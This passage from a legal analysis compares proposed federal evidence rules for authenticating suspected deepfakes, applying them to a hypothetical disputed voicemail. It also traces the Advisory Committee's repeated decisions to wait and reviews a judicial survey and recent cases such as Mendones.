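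Other similarities are weaker evidence of influence. The Committee's first step now closely resembles Delfino's because both use the phrase "sufficient to support" a finding. But according to the Committee's May 2025 minutes, the wording changed because a member found "a jury reasonably could find" clunky, and Capra suggested the language of Rule 104(b) instead. The two-step structure cannot have come from Delfino's Revised Proposal, since Capra's amendment had it four months earlier.

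The Committee draft resembles Delfino's Original Proposal in how it divides the work between judge and jury. Capra suggested this division in 2023, when he wanted to keep half of her rule, and he may have carried the idea over into the draft. But the later papers present the draft as a revision of Grimm and Grossman's rule, and none credits Delfino with the division.

### One voicemail under six rules

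Suppose the sister identifies the partner's voice, and the partner produces a forensic report concluding that generative AI made the voicemail. A reasonable juror could believe either of them. The table shows the result if the judge thinks there is a 55% chance that the voicemail is genuine, and the result if the judge thinks there is a 40% chance. It leaves aside other objections, such as hearsay, and assumes that the judge applies the preponderance standard under both of Delfino's proposals.

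| Rule | 55% chance that it is genuine | 40% chance that it is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Current Rule 901 | Admit | Admit |
| Delfino's Original Proposal | Admit, and tell the jury to accept it as genuine | Exclude |
| Delfino's Revised Proposal | Admit only with additional proof of reliability | Exclude |
| Grimm–Grossman, April 2024 | Admit without the special balancing test | Balance value against prejudice |
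| Grimm–Grossman, later version | Balance value against prejudice | Balance value against prejudice |
| Committee draft | Admit, and let the jury decide | Exclude |

Under the current rule, the judge's estimate doesn't matter because the sister's testimony is enough, but under the Original Proposal the estimate decides the question. If the judge thinks the voicemail is only 55% likely to be genuine, the jurors must still treat it as certainly genuine.

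Under the Revised Proposal, a judge may have to exclude a recording that he or she thinks is probably genuine. If the plaintiff's only evidence is her sister's testimony, she has authenticated the voicemail under Rule 901(b) but has no additional proof of its reliability, so the judge must exclude it even if he or she thinks it is 55% likely to be genuine. A phone company's log might supply that proof, though it would probably also raise the judge's estimate. If the judge followed the looser test in Delfino's commentary, the voicemail could be admitted even at 40%.

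The April 2024 version of the Grimm–Grossman proposal and the Committee draft both divide cases at a 50% chance that the recording is genuine. If the chance is 40%, the Committee draft excludes the voicemail, but the Grimm–Grossman rule could still admit it. Under the formula given earlier, this would happen if the voicemail's value if genuine were more than one and a half times the harm it would do if fake. At exactly even odds, the jury hears the voicemail under the April 2024 version because the partner has not proved it fake, but does not hear it under the Committee draft because the plaintiff has not proved it authentic.

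Under the later Grimm–Grossman version, the forensic report triggers balancing at either estimate. A judge with an estimate of 55% could exclude the voicemail because a false threat would be so damaging, but another judge with the same estimate could admit it.

The Committee draft seems the best of these rules for this case. It gives a clear result at both estimates, and the partner can still show the jury his forensic report if he loses. But the result depends on the judge's estimate, and nobody has shown how accurate such estimates are. Two careful judges could hear the same testimony from the sister, read the same report and arrive at 55% and 40%.

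Capra told the Committee in May 2026 that its draft would have changed the results of two recent cases, according to the minutes attached to Furman's report. A federal court in Virginia had held that a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video despite a credible deepfake challenge. Under the draft, the judge would have had to find the video probably genuine before admitting it. A New York appeals court had excluded a video as a deepfake, holding that the proponent had not sufficiently authenticated it. The dissent objected that proponents would now have to disprove fakery in every case. The draft would have required the challenger to produce evidence of fabrication first.

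## Whether a deepfake rule is needed now: the Committee's decision to wait

Capra's two examples did not persuade the Committee to publish its draft. In May 2026 the members chose to wait, as they had at every stage since October 2023. They had not known in 2023 what a deepfake rule should contain, but by 2026 they had largely settled that and were arguing about whether the courts needed the rule.

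### From a seminar to a draft in reserve

The Committee made no decision on any deepfake proposal at its October 2023 meeting. Patrick Schiltz, the federal judge who then chaired the Committee, reported in December 2023 that the members needed more information to determine "what kind of amendment, if any, would be necessary." They also worried that a rule would be outdated by the time it took effect. Schiltz described the Grimm–Grossman proposal but did not mention Delfino's.

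The Committee heard from a panel of experts on April 19, 2024, and then rejected the Grimm–Grossman proposal. According to Law360, it considered the challenger's initial burden "too high" and reasoned that courts had dealt adequately with forged evidence for years. The members agreed that nobody should get an inquiry merely by calling an item a deepfake, but they doubted that courts needed a new rule for this.

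By November 8, 2024, the Committee wanted a deepfake rule ready in case it was wrong to wait. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) describes a plan to write the rule and keep it in draft form indefinitely. Shapiro, the Justice Department's representative, wanted a rule "in the bullpen," ready if needed. Richard Sullivan, an appeals judge on the Committee, thought the greatest safeguard against deepfakes was that lawyers would be disbarred for knowingly offering them.

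The Committee considered the draft deepfake rule in May 2025, when the chair also pointed members to Delfino's Revised Proposal. It kept the draft on its agenda without publishing it. According to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, this was because members saw less need for public comment on deepfakes and now had a provision they could use quickly if problems arose.

In November 2025, some members wanted to publish the draft in the spring, while others wanted a survey of judges first, according to the minutes in the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Capra said that trial judges had told him they often faced deepfake arguments that never appeared in published opinions. Shapiro took this as a sign that the existing rules were working.

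The May 2026 debate ended without a vote. Capra saw considerable merit in publishing the draft, and the federal public defender on the Committee supported publication. Shapiro opposed it, although the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring a similar standard. At least two other members thought a rule was premature. Furman reported afterward that an amendment was not warranted "at least for now." The Committee would keep refining its draft so that it could act without delay if one became warranted.

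### Delfino's reply to the Committee

Delfino publicly criticized the Committee in 2024, after its report on its April meeting. She told Law360 that treating deepfakes as just another forgery problem was "an oversimplification" and that the members were "being a little too cautious." She expected that in almost any case involving an image or a voice, someone would soon claim it was fake. She said the Committee had seen "little waves that they can ride," while she was looking farther out and saw larger ones.

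She also complained that the Committee had dismissed her proposal "out of hand." That description fits the October 2023 minutes better than it fits the Reporter's memorandum, and it is no longer how the Committee treats her work. In an April 2026 memorandum in the agenda book, Capra wrote that the Committee "was persuaded by a report submitted by Professor Rebecca Delfino" to limit its draft to generative AI, and he reprinted several paragraphs of her argument. Her larger ideas have had less attention. The minutes of November 2025 and May 2026 record no discussion of her reliability requirement and no vote on either version of her rule.

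### Is a deepfake just another forgery?

The forgery comparison works well for unsupported accusations, because courts can reject a bare claim that a video is a deepfake just as they reject bare claims of hacking. At the May 2026 meeting, one member added that litigants have long called experts to dispute signatures and that offering a deepfake is a crime. Riana Pfefferkorn of the Stanford Internet Observatory told Law360 in 2024 that courts were handling the issue "ably enough" and that no change seemed urgent, though she thought the question worth revisiting.

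The comparison is weaker once a challenger has real evidence, because testimony like the sister's can still get the voicemail before the jury. A forged signature raises the same legal problem, but Furman saw three practical differences: deepfakes are very easy to make, they are very hard to detect, and juries find it difficult to disregard a recording of someone doing something. Delfino's charge of oversimplification is fair on this point.

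Ed Cheng, a law professor whose essay Capra excerpted in his memorandum, argues that jurors will adapt. If anyone can fake a video, people will stop trusting videos on their own and will ask who is vouching for them. Courts deal similarly with eyewitnesses, whom jurors also tend to trust too much, by relying on cross-examination and experts. Capra answered that deepfakes would fool jurors for a long time before the jurors adjusted, and that a general loss of trust would make them doubt genuine recordings as well as fake ones. Cheng's solution also depends on the witness knowing the truth, which an honest witness like the sister may not.

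Both sides have argued from the speed of technical change. In its 2024 report the Committee called three years "like a lifetime" in this field, and feared that a rule general enough to last might be too general to help. Shapiro made a similar point in 2026, urging the members to wait and see how the race between fakes and detectors developed. Capra replied that a rule published that summer could not take effect before December 1, 2028, and that the Committee could publish a draft, watch the courts for a year and withdraw it if nothing happened. Five public comments on Rule 707 had asked for a deepfake rule, even though Rule 707 does not deal with deepfakes. One member objected to Capra's plan, saying that the Committee normally publishes a rule when it is ready to propose one and that it had other ways to gather information.

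Capra's argument about timing is stronger. A finished draft saves the Committee the time it takes to write one, but the draft must still go through public comment and every later approval. If the Committee published it in the summer of 2027, it could not take effect before December 2029. The draft's definition of generative AI is also more likely to become outdated than its requirement to prove authenticity by a preponderance of the evidence, which does not depend on how anyone makes a fake.

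### What the judges reported

The strongest evidence for waiting is a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, which the agenda book reproduces. In January 2026 the Center wrote to all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, and to the judges of two specialized courts, and 931 (45%) replied. Fifteen said that a litigant in one of their cases had challenged a video, photograph or audio item as a deepfake.

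Disputes about deepfakes were plainly rare in federal court. Of the fifteen judges who had seen such a challenge in 2024 and 2025, ten had seen one, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of roughly 24 to 28. If the judges who did not reply had encountered such challenges at the same rate, about 33 of the approximately 2,070 judges surveyed had seen one.

This does not show that deepfakes themselves were rare. The question was whether a litigant had objected, so the count includes false accusations against genuine recordings and leaves out fakes that nobody challenged. The survey's definition also covered only images, video and audio, not forged emails or documents. Erica Yew, a California state judge quoted in Capra's memorandum, believes that AI-made evidence is "happening much more frequently than is reported publicly," and knows of no central place where courts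 can record it.

How many fakes go unchallenged probably depends on what they show. The partner knows whether he left the voicemail and would object to a fake one, but an insurance company that receives a photograph of a dented car has no firsthand knowledge of the damage. The low count is therefore fairly reassuring about fabricated recordings of an opposing party, and much less so about fabricated pictures of property, injuries or places.

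However, undetected fakes are a poor argument for most of the proposed rules. The Committee draft, the Grimm–Grossman proposal and Delfino's Revised Proposal all require a challenger to present evidence, so none of them would catch a fake that nobody suspects. Her Original Proposal would put every recording before a judge, but the judge would still need some reason to doubt it. For the other three, the number of challenges is a reasonable measure of how often courts would use the rule today. It could underestimate future use if, as Shapiro predicted, a new rule encouraged parties to claim that evidence was fake.

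The judges' opinions partly support each side. Of the judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge and who answered the question, 55% wanted the authenticity rules amended, compared with only five of the fifteen who had faced one. Experience may make the problem seem more manageable, but fifteen judges are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Their answers about the challenger's first step are more useful. Among the judges without experience, 82% would require some initial showing before looking into a claim of fakery, and 679 of them described what they would want. About 42% mentioned some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, and another 35% would accept a reasoned argument. Only 3% would insist on an expert. Delfino's commentary calls for expert or technical proof at this stage, which is far more than most of these judges would require. The answers also suggest that Furman was right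 that a sworn denial might often be enough.

### Allegations and proven fakes

Capra's April 2026 memorandum in the agenda book discusses seven recent state and federal cases in which someone raised the possibility of a deepfake. A court found that a party had offered a deepfake in only one of them.

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted videos that supposedly showed a witness speaking. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared them with a video of the real person and found that in the submitted videos the voice was monotone, the word choices were odd and the mouth did not match the words. The metadata of one video listed an iPhone 6, although the plaintiffs' account required a much newer phone. Kolakowski dismissed the lawsuit as a sanction.

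*Mendones* shows that people try to pass off deepfakes in court, and that a judge can catch a bad one under existing law. Capra called the deepfake in that case "one of the worst deepfakes ever." Kolakowski was suspicious of other items the plaintiffs had submitted, but wrote that the court lacked the time, money and expertise to examine them. The Committee draft would have made the plaintiffs prove those items authentic if the defendants first produced evidence of fabrication.

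Most of the other cases involved accusations with little evidence behind them. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing over a scuffle with casino security claimed that the defendants had inserted speech into the footage, and pointed to a jolt lasting 2.44 seconds. The court watched the footage, considered a forensic report and found no alteration. In *State v. Amyda* (2026), an Iowa appeals court upheld the use of a video of sexual abuse because the defendant had no evidence that it was fake, though he had still been able to claim so at trial. The case involving Elon Musk that Law360 mentioned alongside Delfino's criticism also concerned an allegation. Such cases are much better examples of the liar's dividend than of widespread fake evidence.

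Two of the seven cases suggest that courts are handling the problem inconsistently. *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), the Virginia decision that Capra later raised with the Committee, closely resembles the voicemail example. (The May 2026 minutes refer to a video, but Capra's memorandum describes an audio recording of a phone call.) The defendant denied being the speaker and called the recording a deepfake. After a hearing, the court accepted the recording because someone who knew the defendant's voice had recognized it.

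In *Matter of M.S.* (2026), by contrast, New York's highest court ruled 4–3 that a family court should not have relied on videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The majority did not find that the videos were fake. It noted that a person who had held them was technically skilled, and it gave little weight to the match between the room in the videos and the real one. Judge Singas, dissenting, quoted the Committee draft as a more sensible approach.

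These two decisions support the Committee draft more strongly than the survey does, because one court may have required too little of the proponent and the other too little of the challenger. They give less support to Delfino's central idea of moving the decision from jury to judge, because in both cases, as in *Mendones* and *DeMissie*, a judge was already deciding whether the recording was genuine. A new rule could have changed the standard of proof the judge applied.

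The most troubling example came from a judge who responded to the Federal Judicial Center's survey. In *United States v. Hernandez*, a federal case in Texas, an informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later had that indictment dismissed without explaining why. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and the details emerged in open court only at the informant's sentencing in January 2026. The Center confirms in its account that the recordings were false, but does not say whether the informant used AI.

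*Hernandez* shows that a fake can do great harm without being counted among courtroom challenges, but it offers little support for a new Rule 901(c). Apart from the rules on privilege, the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply before a grand jury, so neither Delfino's rule nor the Committee's would have prevented the indictment. The threat of prosecution, on which some members rely, did not prevent the indictment either.

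Louisiana has tried to stop fakes earlier with Act 250 of 2025, which requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. The requirement builds on the professional discipline that Sullivan considered the best safeguard, and it could discourage lawyers from accepting a client's convenient recording without question. It offers less protection when the client's fake is good enough to pass a diligent check, or when a party has no lawyer.

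### The October 2026 session

The Committee planned to examine the need for a rule at its next meeting, on October 15, 2026, in Boston. Capra proposed two morning panels, followed by a discussion among the members. AI experts would discuss the technology and the best terms for a rule, and civil and criminal lawyers would describe what they had seen in court. Furman wanted advice on whether the draft should cover all AI, and on whether it was necessary "now, in the future, or at all." Litigators could help with a question the survey had left open, since they see evidence that never reaches a judge.

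Rule 707 was also to go before the experts, although it addresses whether output that everyone agrees came from AI is reliable, rather than whether an item is genuine.

Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. It cites concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Shelving the project would be a clear reversal for Rule 707, which had already been through a round of public comment. It would change less for the deepfake draft, which the Committee had meant to keep in reserve since November 2024.
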